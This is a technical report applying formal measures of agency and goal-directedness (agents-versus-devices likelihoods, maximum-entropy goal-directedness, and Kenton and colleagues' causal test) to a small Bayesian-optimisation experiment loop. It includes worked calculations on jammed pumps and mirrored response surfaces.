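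Suppose that the observer gives equal weight to four rules from the first section: the upper confidence bound with κ = 0, 1 or 2, and expected improvement. Given the loop's record at each step, κ = 1 predicts all five queries, κ = 0 misses one, expected improvement misses three, and κ = 2 misses four. Their likelihoods are 1/6, 1/210, 1/20,580 and 1/72,030, respectively. Within the agent mixture, the observer becomes 97 percent sure that κ is 1. The mixture as a whole still has a posterior probability of 0.997 against the table, so not knowing the rule weakens the case for the learning agent very little.

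### A rule against repeats

Many working loops are not allowed to repeat an experiment. *A Modular Agentic Framework for Synthetically Constrained Multi-Objective Hit-to-Lead Optimization* (2026) describes a search for drug-like molecules in which the loop checks each recommendation against a ledger and removes any molecule it has already characterized. *Range-Aware Bayesian Optimization for Discovering Diverse Designs within Target Property Windows* (2026) allows 50 evaluations per run and no duplicates.

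Zhang, John and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Optimization for Mixed-Variable Problems in the Natural Sciences*, explain why a loop may need a rule against repeating settings. When the model allows for noise, a setting's predicted value stays somewhat uncertain even after the loop has measured it, so that setting can keep scoring highest. On a continuous scale the loop would move to a point very close by, but with discrete settings it may choose the same point indefinitely and get stuck at a setting that isn't the best. Zhang and colleagues are searching for the lowest value, so they prevent this by adding a penalty of a million to the predicted value of every setting already tried. They acknowledge that repeats can be useful when readings are noisy.

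With a rule against repeats, the eight-setting loop still goes from 1 to 8 and then to 6. It can't return to 6, so it queries setting 5, which has the next-highest score, and then setting 7. The table now has a new situation at each of these four queries and gives each a probability of 1/8, for a likelihood of 1/4096. For the informed agent, setting 6 is still the only right answer, so three of the four queries are errors and the likelihood is 1/7³ × 1/(5 × 4) = 1/6860. The learning agent's acquisition rule now includes the ban on repeats, so all four queries are correct and the likelihood is 1/5.

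| Description | Likelihood with repeats | Probability of "agent" | Likelihood without repeats | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device: table keyed on the last query | 1/7680 | | 1/4096 | |
| Informed agent | 1/210 | 0.97 | 1/6860 | 0.37 |
| Learning agent | 1/6 | 0.999 | 1/5 | 0.999 |

A housekeeping rule reversed the first verdict. Both runs have the same surrogate model and scores up to the fourth query, when the probability of the informed-agent description is 0.60 in each. After that, the probability rises each time the unrestricted loop returns to setting 6 and falls when the restricted loop does something else, although the restricted loop has no choice.

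The informed agent's description is wrong here because it includes the option of repeating a setting, which the loop doesn't have. If the observer removes the settings already tried from the choices open to both the agent and the device, the informed agent would want 6 first, then 5 or 7 equally. The loop makes only one error by that standard. The likelihoods become 1/240 for the informed agent and 1/840 for the device, and the probability of "agent" recovers to 0.78. For the learning agent it is 0.99. The result therefore depends on whether the observer treats the ban on repeats as part of the loop's situation or as evidence about its goals.

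### When the device class contains the program

The tables used so far are a weak comparison because they ignore the readings, so they can't predict that the loop will go to a different setting on a different surface. The observer could instead include the loop's own program among the devices, since it is a rule that turns past queries and readings into the next query.

The program predicts every query, and with the same allowance for errors as the learning agent, it also gets a likelihood of 1/6. The allowance has to be the same because a program with no possibility of error would get a likelihood of 1, which would lower the probability of "agent" to 0.14 for a reason unrelated to goals.

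If the program is the only device, the probability of "agent" is exactly 0.5. It is 0.67 if the observer splits the device weight equally between the program and the tables, and 0.99 if the program gets one percent. The result depends on these prior weights, and more experiments wouldn't settle it. The learning agent and the program make identical predictions on every surface, so each new query multiplies both likelihoods by the same number.

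Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat, which Dennett thought barely qualified for the intentional stance, "on the knife edge" because its mechanical and intentional descriptions are about equally simple. "If the temperature is below the command, start heating" is about as simple as "make sure the temperature is close to the command". The same is true of the loop, which can be described as "compute the scores and output the setting with the highest" or "it wants the highest score". They contrast the thermostat with the policy network of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which responds to each board position without any search. A mechanical description of the network would be a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" is short. The eight-setting loop has no such list of weights, so its mechanical description is short too.

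### Weighting by length and by speed

Orseau and colleagues suggest two ways to choose the prior weights less arbitrarily. One is Solomonoff's prior, which covers every computable device and gives a program L bits long a weight of 2^(−L). If the system's behavior follows a computable rule, the weighted mixture of devices soon predicts it almost as well as the rule itself would.

Allowing a device to be any program makes it hard to compare agents with devices, because some programs are interpreters that take the description of any agent and work out what it would do. An observer can rewrite any agent as a device by adding an interpreter of fixed length. However long the observer watches, the evidence can never favor the agent description by more bits than the interpreter's length. For the loop, the interpreter is little more than an instruction to pick the highest score. Small differences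 in length matter because each bit doubles or halves the odds. If one description is ten bits shorter, little more than a single character of program text, the probability of "agent" moves from 0.5 to 0.999 or 0.001, depending on which is shorter. The length of a description also depends on the programming language, so the observer could change the verdict by changing the language.

The other suggestion is a speed prior, which also accounts for a program's running time. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) describes it as a distribution that puts low probability on sequences that no program can compute efficiently. An interpreter that has to plan on an agent's behalf may be short but slow, so a speed prior penalizes it, and the agent description can then have the higher posterior probability.

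Orseau and colleagues warn that the comparison can favor the agent description too much, because the observer solves for the agent's best actions without penalizing the description for the computation required. If any device can also be represented as an agent, then everything may look like an agent. They suggest doubling the penalty for the length L of a goal, from 2^(−L) to 2^(−2L), which further divides the weight of a 20-bit goal by about a million. They give no derivation for the factor of two.

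A speed prior would hardly affect the eight-setting loop, whose program scores only eight candidates per query. It would matter more in a laboratory such as Burger and colleagues', where an optimizer searches ten variables. The prior would penalize the device description, but not the agent description, for the computing time that search takes. A larger search space could therefore make a loop look more like an agent even if its formula stayed the same. Even the speed prior isn't practical to compute exactly. Filan and colleagues prove that their version takes doubly exponential time and that no polynomial-time method exists.

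### Goals made to order

The list of goals affects the result as much as the list of devices. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove that for any deterministic behavior there is some combination of goal and beliefs for which that behavior is the only optimal one. One such combination attributes to the system the belief that it will have no hope of success unless it does exactly what it does. McGregor and colleagues call this result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and name the method of Orseau and colleagues among the approaches that would have to overcome it. If every goal were admissible without penalty, every deterministic system would be classified as an agent.

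A prior that gives longer descriptions less weight can deal with this objection in the loop's case. Naming one of eight settings takes three bits, so a goal that prescribes the sequence 8, 6, 6, 6, 6 takes at least 15 bits and has a weight of at most 1/32,768. Multiplied by the likelihood of 1/6, that is about 1/197,000, compared with 1/7680 for the table. If this were the only goal considered, the loop would have a probability of only 0.04 of being an agent. The observer needs the prior to distinguish the goal of getting the highest score from a goal of doing whatever the loop did.

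Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue more broadly that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that such measures show only how well a formal model fits a system. Orseau and colleagues could accept most of this, since they present their probability as relative to an observer. The loop's results support Rajcic and Søgaard on this point, because the same five queries gave probabilities from 0.04 to 0.999, depending on which devices and goals were included.

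### Too little to compress, and a jammed pump

One criticism in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) applies even if the observer can settle on priors. The paper treats the method as a test of compression, in which a system is an agent if knowing its goal allows a shorter description of its behavior. In a small problem, there may be nothing to shorten. Suppose a loop makes one query and has two settings to choose from. The device's table gives each choice a probability of 1/2. The agent equation also gives 1/2, whether the choice is right or wrong, because it averages over error rates from 0 to 1. The probability of "agent" is therefore 0.5 whatever the loop does. With eight settings, a single query that is correct by the informed agent's standard would raise it to 0.8, so the eight-setting example is large enough to escape this criticism.

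Kenton and colleagues also object that the method uses only a system's actual behavior, so it may count a system as an agent when that behavior is optimal by accident. Their example is a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock reduces the flow of water very well, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

Laboratory equipment could easily behave like such a rock. If the pump in the eight-setting example jams, every experiment runs at setting 6 whatever the computer requests. An observer who sees only the settings then records 6 at every step, including the first. The informed agent matches all five settings in queries 2 to 6 and gets a likelihood of 1/6. The table gives the five repeats probabilities of 1/8, 2/9, 3/10, 4/11 and 5/12, which multiply to 1/792. The probability that the jammed pump is an agent is 792/798, or about 0.99. The working loop scored lower,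 at 0.97, because it used a query on setting 8.

If the same pump had jammed at setting 3, where the outcome is 0, every query would count as an error and the probability would be 0.008. Adding more goals makes the problem worse. With eight goals, one for each setting, the probability is 0.94 wherever the pump jams, because one of the goals always fits.

Including a device that always repeats its last setting would remove the pump's advantage, but the observer would have to think of that device beforehand, and the result would then depend on the prior weight given to it, as it did for the loop's program. Kenton and colleagues prefer to ask whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects, and a jammed pump would not.

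## Maximum-entropy goal-directedness: scoring how well a goal predicts the queries

The agents-and-devices comparison needs a list of devices, and its result for the loop changed with that list. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses a single alternative, choosing at random. It also starts from Dennett, but it measures how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming a goal than by guessing. The paper calls this score maximum entropy goal-directedness and tests it only on simulated agents in a small grid, so the scores for the eight-setting loop are new calculations.

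### The diagram and the most random policy

The method begins with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show which variables directly affect which others. Each variable is a chance event, a utility (how good the result is), or a decision. Chance and utility variables have fixed probabilities given the variables that point to them, but a decision has no probabilities until the observer supplies a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each choice in each situation.

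In the paper's main example, a mouse starts in the middle of a grid with cheese to its left or right, each equally likely. The mouse sees where the cheese is and moves left or right. Arrows run from the cheese's position to the mouse's move, and from both to whether the mouse gets the cheese. The utility is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

The observer now needs to know what "it wants cheese" predicts. Predicting a perfect mouse would rule out clumsy ones, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every average utility that some policy could achieve. For each, they take the most random policy that achieves it, which adds no assumptions beyond the goal and the level of success. For a single decision, these policies all have the same form:

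P(choice) is proportional to exp(β × expected utility of the choice)

The number β is the rationality parameter. At zero, the policy chooses at random. As β rises, the policy concentrates on the best choice, and a negative β makes it favor bad ones. The score uses whichever β predicts the system best:

score = highest value, over all β, of the average of [ln P(choice) − ln(1 / number of options)]

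The score is measured in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. For a mouse that goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time, the best β is ln 2, which makes the right move four times as likely as the wrong one. The average log probability of its moves is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln ½ = −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options.

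MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score ranges from zero to the sum, over all decisions, of the logarithm of the number of options. Random choice scores zero. A policy reaches the upper limit if it is the only optimal one, or if it is the only worst one, which is just as predictable. They suggest multiplying the score by −1 when a policy does worse than chance, though they don't do so themselves. Changing the units of the utility, such as reporting hydrogen in micromoles instead of moles, doesn't affect the score.

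They also prove that a system always scores zero for a utility it can't affect. Every policy then has the same expected utility, and the most random one picks queries uniformly at random. For example, if a fault sent pure water to the instrument regardless of the query, a loop would score zero for hydrogen production however cleverly it chose its queries.

An observer who doesn't know the utility function can search a class of utility functions and keep the highest score, or name a target variable and allow every utility function of that variable.

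### Wind, a cliff and a goal that gets easier

MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which an agent must cross from one top corner to the other without stepping onto a cliff between them. Wind pushes the agent one square toward the cliff with probability 0.3. In the unknown-utility version, they used a small neural network to search for the utility function that best predicted the agent's moves.

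In one experiment, the agent followed the best policy but sometimes made a random move. When 10 percent of its moves were random, it scored 2.4 for the true reward and 26.1 for the best utility the network could find. At 50 percent the scores were 0.20 and 2.9, and at 90 percent both were below 0.1.

In the other experiment, the agent always moved optimally while the goal grew from one square to four. Its score for the true reward was 37.8 with one goal square, 21.4 with two, 16.8 with three and 18.9 with four. MacDermott and colleagues describe this as a decline, although the score rises at the last step. They explain that when many policies do well, doing well is weaker evidence of deliberate optimization. The unknown-utility score stayed between 32 and 36, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked as if it wanted those in particular. With one goal square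 it was 34.3, lower than the score for the true reward. The network's search therefore doesn't always find the best utility function, and the algorithm guarantees only a lower bound.

The same effect appears in the eight-setting example. If two settings tied for best, a loop that settled on one of them would score only ln 4 = 1.39, because the goal would no longer determine which of the two it should choose.

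### The settled loop and the exploratory query

Suppose that the loop's utility is the true outcome at the setting it queries. Let u be the average outcome of the queries and A(β) the average, over all eight settings, of exp(β × outcome). The score per query becomes

score = highest value, over all β, of βu − ln A(β)

The settled loop repeats setting 6, so u = 2. As β grows, the policy puts nearly all its probability on setting 6, and the score approaches ln 8 = 2.08, the maximum for eight options.

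The second query, taken alone, tests setting 8 and gets an outcome of 0. A random choice would average 0.375, so the loop did worse than chance and the best β is negative, at −0.51. At that β, A(β) is 0.912 and the score is −ln 0.912 = 0.09. By this measure, the exploratory query looks almost aimless, with a slight preference for low outcomes.

A single exploratory query also lowers the score for a whole run. Queries 2 to 6 test settings 8, 6, 6, 6 and 6, with an average outcome of 1.6. The same β applies to all five queries, and the best value, 1.79, gives setting 6 a probability of only 0.68 each time because it must leave some probability for setting 8. The run scores 4.88 nats out of a possible 10.40. Scores in CliffWorld also fall steeply, from 37.8 for the optimal agent with one goal square to 2.4 for one that moves randomly a tenth of the time.

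These figures are based on the true response surface, which the loop doesn't know. The observer could instead use the surrogate model's predictions as the expected utilities. After the reading of −1 at setting 1, the model predicts the highest outcome at setting 8, so the second query is the best choice and scores 2.08. For the third query, the model predicts 0 at setting 8 and −0.029 at setting 6, but the loop chooses 6 because its outcome is more uncertain. That query finds the maximum but scores 0.53 against the model's predictions, compared with 2.08 against the true surface.

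Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, made the same change of standard for a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, moving through a grid toward a goal square. They trained probes, which are small classifiers, to reconstruct the model's internal map of the grid from its activations. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the reconstructed map. The reconstruction was imprecise, and the figure fell to 37.4 percent on maze-like grids. An observer of the loop doesn't need probes, because they can print the surrogate model.

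### A stuck pump and two surfaces

The jammed pump that looked like an agent in the comparison with devices scores 2.08 when stuck at setting 6, where its average outcome is 2. The settled loop gets the same score. The pump also scores 2.08 when stuck at setting 1, because that setting's outcome, −1, is the single worst. On one fixed surface, a system that looks for the best setting gets the same score as one that happens to be there.

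The observer can separate them by letting the surface vary. Suppose the surface is either the original or its mirror image, each with probability ½, and the diagram has an arrow from the surface to the query, so the policy may depend on the surface. The mirror image has the same eight outcomes in a different order, so A(β) doesn't change. The settled loop chooses the best setting on each surface, 6 on the original and 3 on the mirror image, so its score stays at 2.08.

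The pump's outcome is 2 on the original surface and 0 on the reverse, so u = 1. The best β is now 0.772, which gives A(β) = 1.703 and a score of 0.772 − ln 1.703 = 0.24.

| Behavior | Score on the original surface | Score on either surface, with the surface observed |
|---|---|---|
| Loop with κ = 1, settled | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| Pump stuck at setting 6 | 2.08 | 0.24 |
| Loop with κ = 0, settled | 0.09 | 0.09 |
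| Second query of the loop with κ = 1 | 0.09 | 0.57 |

The loop with κ = 0 settles where the outcome is 0 on both surfaces, at setting 8 on the original and setting 1 on the reverse. The second query goes to setting 8 on both surfaces. That is the worst setting on the reverse, so the loop appears to seek low outcomes, with a β of −1.51. This is why the second query scores higher in the last column.

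The result depends on the arrow. Without it, the observer can only compare each setting's frequency with its average outcome. Settings 3 and 6 both have an average outcome of 1. The pump always chooses one of them and the settled loop divides its choices between them, so the pump and the loop both score ln 4 = 1.39. Drawing the arrow is reasonable for a settled loop because its readings have already identified the surface it faces.

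MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score describes a system only in the conditions where the observer has seen it, and that two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if they end up in different situations. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on how well anyone can predict an agent in a new environment from its past behavior, assuming that a model of the world guides the agent. A pump has no such model, but it illustrates the problem because its record on the original surface is the same as the settled loop's. Testing more surfaces helps and brings the score closer to the yes-or-no causal test that Kenton and colleagues propose.

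### Why the numbers don't compare across laboratories

The maximum score grows with the number of options and the number of decisions. A loop with eight settings that gets one query right scores as much as a loop with two settings that gets three right, because ln 8 is three times ln 2. A settled loop gains another 2.08 nats each time it repeats setting 6, so leaving it running overnight raises its total even though nothing about it has changed.

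The limits differ widely between real laboratories. If each of the ten variables in Burger and colleagues' Liverpool search had five possible amounts, one experiment could score at most 16.1 nats, and 688 separately chosen experiments about 11,070. The dye laboratory's optimizer chose 36 mixtures of four liquids. If it could dispense whole microlitres, there would be 2,667,126 possible mixtures, and the limit for the campaign would be 533 nats. With steps of five microlitres, the limit would be 362. The definition assumes a finite number of options, so a continuous setting would have no limit. A higher total for the Liverpool search would therefore mainly reflect its greater size and length.

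MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that a system pursues a goal. Larger problems allow more evidence, so on this interpretation it isn't a defect that the score grows with problem size. But the total can't be used to rank laboratories by how goal-directed their loops are.

Dividing by the maximum removes some of the effect, but the score still depends on which settings the chemist lists as options. Consider a loop that settles at setting 5, where the outcome is 1. It scores 0.24 out of 2.08, or 12 percent. If the chemist adds eight settings that nobody would try, each with an outcome of −10, and the loop still settles at 5, it scores 0.93 out of 2.77, or 34 percent, because it now gets credit for avoiding them.

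The score is also hard to calculate in practice, because it requires running different policies in the same environment, and MacDermott and colleagues say that observational data alone isn't enough. In the eight-setting example the outcomes are known, but a laboratory runs the loop because it doesn't know them. The laboratory's best substitute would be a surface fitted to campaign data, like the one on which Burger and colleagues reran their optimizer, and any error in that surface would carry over to the score.

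### When the goal is in the configuration file

Rajcic and Søgaard direct much of their criticism at this measure. One objection is about how finely to specify a goal. They ask whether a mouse that heads for cheese wants that piece, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry, and whether it would still go if it could eat the cheese only later. An observer can always add another condition to a goal, and often no behavior in the experiment distinguishes the goals with and without it. A related objection is that goals have no sharp boundaries, for example when someone swaps the cheese for cream cheese, or gives the mouse legal ownership of the cheese but no access to it.

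A chemist who sets up a loop writes the objective in its configuration file. For the dye laboratory, the objective is the mean squared distance between three absorbances and their targets. This settles most of the questions in the cheese example, because the optimizer uses only that number. The objections still apply to the chemist's own goal. Someone who wants a particular color will accept some substitutes and reject others, and the file doesn't list which ones.

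Even an exact objective can leave out whether every query should do well or only the best one. The total of 4.88 nats assumes that every query counts. But a chemist who takes the best result at the end needs the loop to find setting 6 only once. Of the 32,768 possible sequences of five queries, 15,961 include setting 6, so random guessing succeeds almost half the time. For that goal, the same queries score only ln(32,768 / 15,961) = 0.72 nats.

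Leaving the goal open inflates the score instead. If the observer allows any utility function of the outcome, the second query's score rises from 0.09 to 1.39, because a loop whose goal was an outcome of exactly 0 would choose setting 3 or 8. Allowing any utility function of the setting itself raises the score to 2.08. MacDermott and colleagues warn that every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed toward its own actions if the class of utility functions is rich enough. The acquisition score is a function of the record and the query, so making it the loop's goal also gives 2.08 at every step and tells the observer very little. The chemist wrote the file before the run, so an observer who uses its objective can't fit the goal to the queries afterwards.

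Rajcic and Søgaard also question the result about goals that a system can't affect. In a grid without cheese, every behavior scores zero, which is also the highest possible score there, so they conclude that all behaviors are equally goal-directed toward the missing cheese. For a loop on a flat response surface, it makes more sense to read zero as a lack of evidence, since the same loop would score 2.08 on the original surface. MacDermott and colleagues likewise caution that a lack of evidence needn't mean a lack of goal-directedness.

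Their objection about measurability concerns systems that respond to one another. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the calculation quickly becomes intractable. The objection doesn't apply to a loop running alone, because a mixture of chemicals doesn't anticipate the next query. It does apply when a chemist watches the results and changes the target, as might happen on a platform like RoboChem-Flex. The configuration file then records the current goal but not how the loop's queries will change it.

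A written objective also doesn't guarantee that the loop pursues it well. Two loops whose files differ only in κ could settle at 2.08 and 0.09.

### Separating effort from ability

A low score can mean that a system has a different goal or that it lacks the ability to reach this one. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that earlier measures, including the one by MacDermott and colleagues, mostly track performance. They define goal-directedness as the extent to which a system uses the abilities it has:

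(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance)

Everitt and colleagues estimated the abilities of eight language models by testing them on small tasks, such as judging the height of a block from noisy measurements. They also gave the models larger tasks that combined these skills, such as building the tallest tower from two blocks. The models took fewer measurements per block when the estimate was only one step in a larger task, and most built worse towers than their measured skills allowed. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. They ran these tests in March and April 2025, and newer models may behave differently, but the method doesn't depend on the choice of models.

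For the loop's five queries, actual performance is 1.6 and random performance is 0.375. If full ability meant choosing setting 6 every time, the ratio would be 1.225 / 1.625 = 0.75. This underrates the loop because it had no information pointing to setting 6 at the second query. A fairer maximum would be the best average a program could achieve with the same information, but this maximum depends on which surfaces the observer thinks the program should handle.

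Another approach is to look for goals inside the system. Xu and Rivera extended their behavioral measure to language models by fine-tuning LLaMA-2-7B in two ways, with feedback either on every token of a text or on only one or ten. They treated the sparse feedback as a stand-in for a distant goal and trained a classifier to recognize its effect on the model's activations. The classifier still told the versions apart when the model was fine-tuned on a different set of mathematics problems. This shows that the type of training leaves a detectable difference in the activations, but not that the model has a goal.

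Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that such traces identify goals in general. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a second classifier, given only the networks' weights, did no better than chance at identifying each network's task. They also argue that part of a goal may lie outside the system, as with a mouse that looks for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. Similarly, the dye optimizer's code contains the three target absorbances but not the color that the chemist wants.

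## The causal test: would the loop choose differently if its choices had different effects?

In the comparison with devices, a jammed pump scored as slightly more agent-like than a working loop, and on a single surface the goal-directedness score did not distinguish the two. Both methods use only what a system did. Kenton and colleagues also consider what it would have done in other circumstances, defining an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price.

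The definition leads to two algorithms. Algorithm 1 uses the results of experiments on a system to draw a causal graph. Algorithm 2 uses the graph to label some variables as decisions and others as the goals those decisions serve. Kenton and colleagues apply the algorithms to examples on paper. The example closest to an experiment loop is a slot-machine problem in an appendix, so this report's conclusions about the loop are new.

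### Variables and their mechanisms

The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square otherwise. The mouse gets a utility of 1 for finding the cheese and 0 for missing it. Choosing right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left with probability 0.30.

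The mouse's choice, position and utility are object-level variables. Each has a mechanism variable, which determines how it depends on the object-level variables that directly affect it. The mechanism for position is the chance of slipping, the mechanism for utility is the probable location of the cheese, and the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's decision rule. A mechanised causal graph shows both kinds of variable.

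Causal models usually assume that changing one mechanism leaves the others alone. For example, air gets colder with altitude in the same way in flat and mountainous countries. Agents break this assumption. If the mouse learns that the cheese will now be on the left-hand square with probability 0.9, going left becomes the better choice and the mouse's decision rule changes. The graph therefore has an arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the decision rule. It also has one from the ice's mechanism, because a mouse that slipped three times out of four would do better to aim away from the cheese.

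The mouse has to be able to find out that its choices now have different effects. Kenton and colleagues imagine putting the mouse in the grid many times, with the mouse adapting only to what happened in earlier rounds. A mechanism intervention, such as moving the cheese, applies in every round, so the mouse has time to learn about it. An object-level intervention, such as pushing the mouse to the left once, affects a single round after the learning is over. To measure a mechanism, the observer waits until the mouse has stopped learning and then watches many more rounds (strictly, infinitely many).

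This distinction comes from work on games. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) treats a change made before the players choose their policies as an intervention on mechanisms, and a change made afterwards as an intervention on object-level variables. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the idea to players who each see only some of the interventions. This is relevant to the eight-setting loop, which can detect a change in the response surface only at the settings it queries.

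### Terminal arrows

The mouse's decision rule responds to the ice as well as to the cheese, so a response alone doesn't identify the goal. The mouse has reason to care about the ice only because its position determines whether it finds the cheese. To separate means from ends, the observer cuts variables off from one another with what Kenton and colleagues call a structural mechanism intervention. This is a lasting change after which a variable ignores its object-level inputs. An arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is terminal if it meets two conditions, which Kenton and colleagues leave unnamed:

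- **Own-sake condition:** V's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism after the observer cuts W off from everything it directly affects.
- **No-effect condition:** V's mechanism stops responding to W's mechanism after the observer cuts V off from everything it directly affects.

The arrow from the cheese to the mouse's decision rule meets both conditions. It meets the own-sake condition because utility affects nothing else in the graph, so there are no effects to cut and the decision rule still responds to the cheese. It meets the other because, if the mouse's position no longer depended on its choice, the cheese's location would give the mouse no reason to choose differently and the response would disappear. The arrow from the ice fails the own-sake condition, because the ice stops mattering once utility no longer depends on where the mouse ends up.

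The no-effect condition excludes responses that don't depend on their consequences. A mouse that turned toward the smell of cheese by reflex would keep doing so even if its moves had no effect.

### Algorithms 1 and 2

Algorithm 1 tests every ordered pair of variables, whether object-level or mechanism. For a pair W and V, the experimenter holds all the other variables fixed, varies W and checks whether the distribution of V changes. If it changes for any combination of fixed values, W affects V directly, and Algorithm 1 draws an arrow from W to V. It then checks each arrow between two mechanisms. It marks the arrow as terminal if any pair of experiments shows a response with W cut off, then removes the mark if any pair shows a response with V cut off.

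Algorithm 2 labels a variable as a decision if a terminal arrow points to its mechanism, and as a utility if a terminal arrow starts from its mechanism. Every other variable is a chance variable. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. In the mouse's graph, the only terminal arrow runs from the cheese to the decision rule, so the choice is a decision, finding the cheese is the utility, and position is a chance variable. If no mechanism responds to any other, the system contains no agent.

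Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms together recover the correct graph under five assumptions:

- Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, separate from every other agent's.
- After any mechanism intervention, every agent does what is best for its own utility.
- When several decision rules are equally good, an agent always picks the same one.
- Terminal arrows point only to the mechanisms of decisions.
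- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its inputs in any deterministic way.

They consider the requirement for separate groups the most restrictive assumption. If a robot helps a person and both have the same utility, Algorithm 2 assigns all their decisions to a single agent. The algorithm can still find decisions when some assumptions fail, if the graph includes the utility or a variable on the path to it, and if the interventions change which choice is best in a way the system can respond to. But it may then also mislabel some variables as decisions.

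### Folding a campaign into one decision

The mouse makes the same choice in every round, whereas a loop's queries depend on its earlier readings. Kenton and colleagues cover such a case in an appendix on bandits. A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses one arm of a slot machine and receives a reward, and its policy in round two depends on the arm and reward in round one. They take two steps to reduce the two rounds to a single decision.

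The first step is to marginalise, which means removing round one's arm and reward from the graph while keeping the influence they carried. Round one's reward mechanism affected the next policy through the reward, so after this step a direct arrow runs from that mechanism to the policy.

The other step merges the two rounds, so that the two reward mechanisms become one variable and the two policies become another. Intervening on a merged variable sets it in both rounds, but observing it means observing its value in round two. The resulting graph has an arm, a reward and their mechanisms. It also has an arrow from the reward mechanism to the policy, which is terminal because the reward has no further effects. Algorithm 2 labels the arm as a decision and the reward as its utility.

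A loop's queries correspond to the bandit's arms and its readings to the rewards. The response surface is the reward mechanism, as long as the instrument reports the true outcome. Unlike in the bandit, a reading at one setting also gives information about neighbouring settings, which changes how the policy responds but not the shape of the graph. The loop also uses its entire record, not only the previous round, so the observer has to marginalise over every earlier query and reading.

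After the fold, the record is no longer a separate variable. The decision rule, previously a function from the record to the next query, is now the setting that the loop queries in the last round. A mechanism intervention means choosing a new response surface before the campaign starts and keeping it until the end.

### The settled loop

To test the own-sake condition, the observer needs two surfaces that lead to different queries. The original surface and its mirror image are enough because the loop settles at 6 on one and at 3 on the other. The reading affects nothing else in the folded graph, so the observer has no links to cut.

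In the no-effect condition, the observer makes the reading independent of the query, so every setting gives the same number and the observer can choose only what that number is. The table shows the loop's queries on three of these flat surfaces.

| Response surface | Queries | Settled query |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 8, 6, 6, ... | 6 |
| Reversed | 1, 8, 3, 3, ... | 3 |
| −1 at every setting | 1, 8, 4, 6, 2, 3, 5, 7, 1, 1, ... | 1 |
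| 1 at every setting | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 1, 1, ... | 1 |
| 2 at every setting | 1, 1, 1, ... | 1 |

The loop also ends at setting 1 when the flat surface has any other constant value. Every setting it has measured scores that value, and it keeps exploring while some unmeasured setting scores higher. When none does, the measured settings tie for the highest score, and the tie rule selects the lowest-numbered one. This is always setting 1, because the loop started there.

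The arrow from the reading's mechanism to the decision rule is therefore terminal. Algorithm 2 labels the query as a decision and the reading as its utility, so the settled loop counts as an agent. A pump jammed at setting 6 would stay at 6 on every surface in the table. No arrow points into its mechanism, so it doesn't count as an agent, although it scored high on the other two tests.

The loop with κ = 0 also passes. It settles at setting 8 on the original surface and at setting 1 on the reversed one, and the argument about flat surfaces also applies to it. The loop that uses expected improvement fails, because once it has measured every setting it keeps returning to setting 1, whatever the surface. A chemist could still find the best setting by looking up the best result in the loop's record.

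Whether the loop passes also depends on its starting setting. Suppose the loop with κ = 1 starts at setting 5. If every setting gives 2, the loop stays at 5, because the neighbouring settings score only 1.87. If every setting gives −1, it tries all eight and ends at 1. The settled query therefore depends on a number it can't affect, so the loop fails the no-effect condition. It fails from every starting setting except 1. Changing the tie rule so that the loop returns to its starting setting would make it pass from all eight.

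Kenton and colleagues call this an unmotivated switch, and they exclude it by assuming that agents always break ties in the same way. An observer could reasonably treat the failure from setting 5 as a quirk of the tie rule, since every setting is equally good on a flat surface. But the observer would then be using knowledge of how the loop works to overrule the algorithm.

The loop also violates the assumption that agents always do what is best. If the outcome at setting 5 rises from 1 to 3, the loop never detects the change and still settles at 6. The terminal arrow remains, because one pair of surfaces that changes the query is enough to draw it. But because the assumption fails, the theorem doesn't guarantee the labels for this loop.

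### The loop in mid-campaign

If the observer instead reads the loop's decision at the second query, the own-sake condition still holds. The reversed surface doesn't show this, because the loop goes to setting 8 on both surfaces. A surface with an outcome of 2 at setting 1 does show it, because the loop then stays at 1.

The no-effect condition fails because the second query depends on the constant reading, even though the query can't change that reading. The second query is 8 if every setting gives −1 and 1 if every setting gives 2. Algorithm 1 removes the terminal mark, and Algorithm 2 labels the query and the reading as chance. By this interpretation, the eight-setting loop contains no agent.

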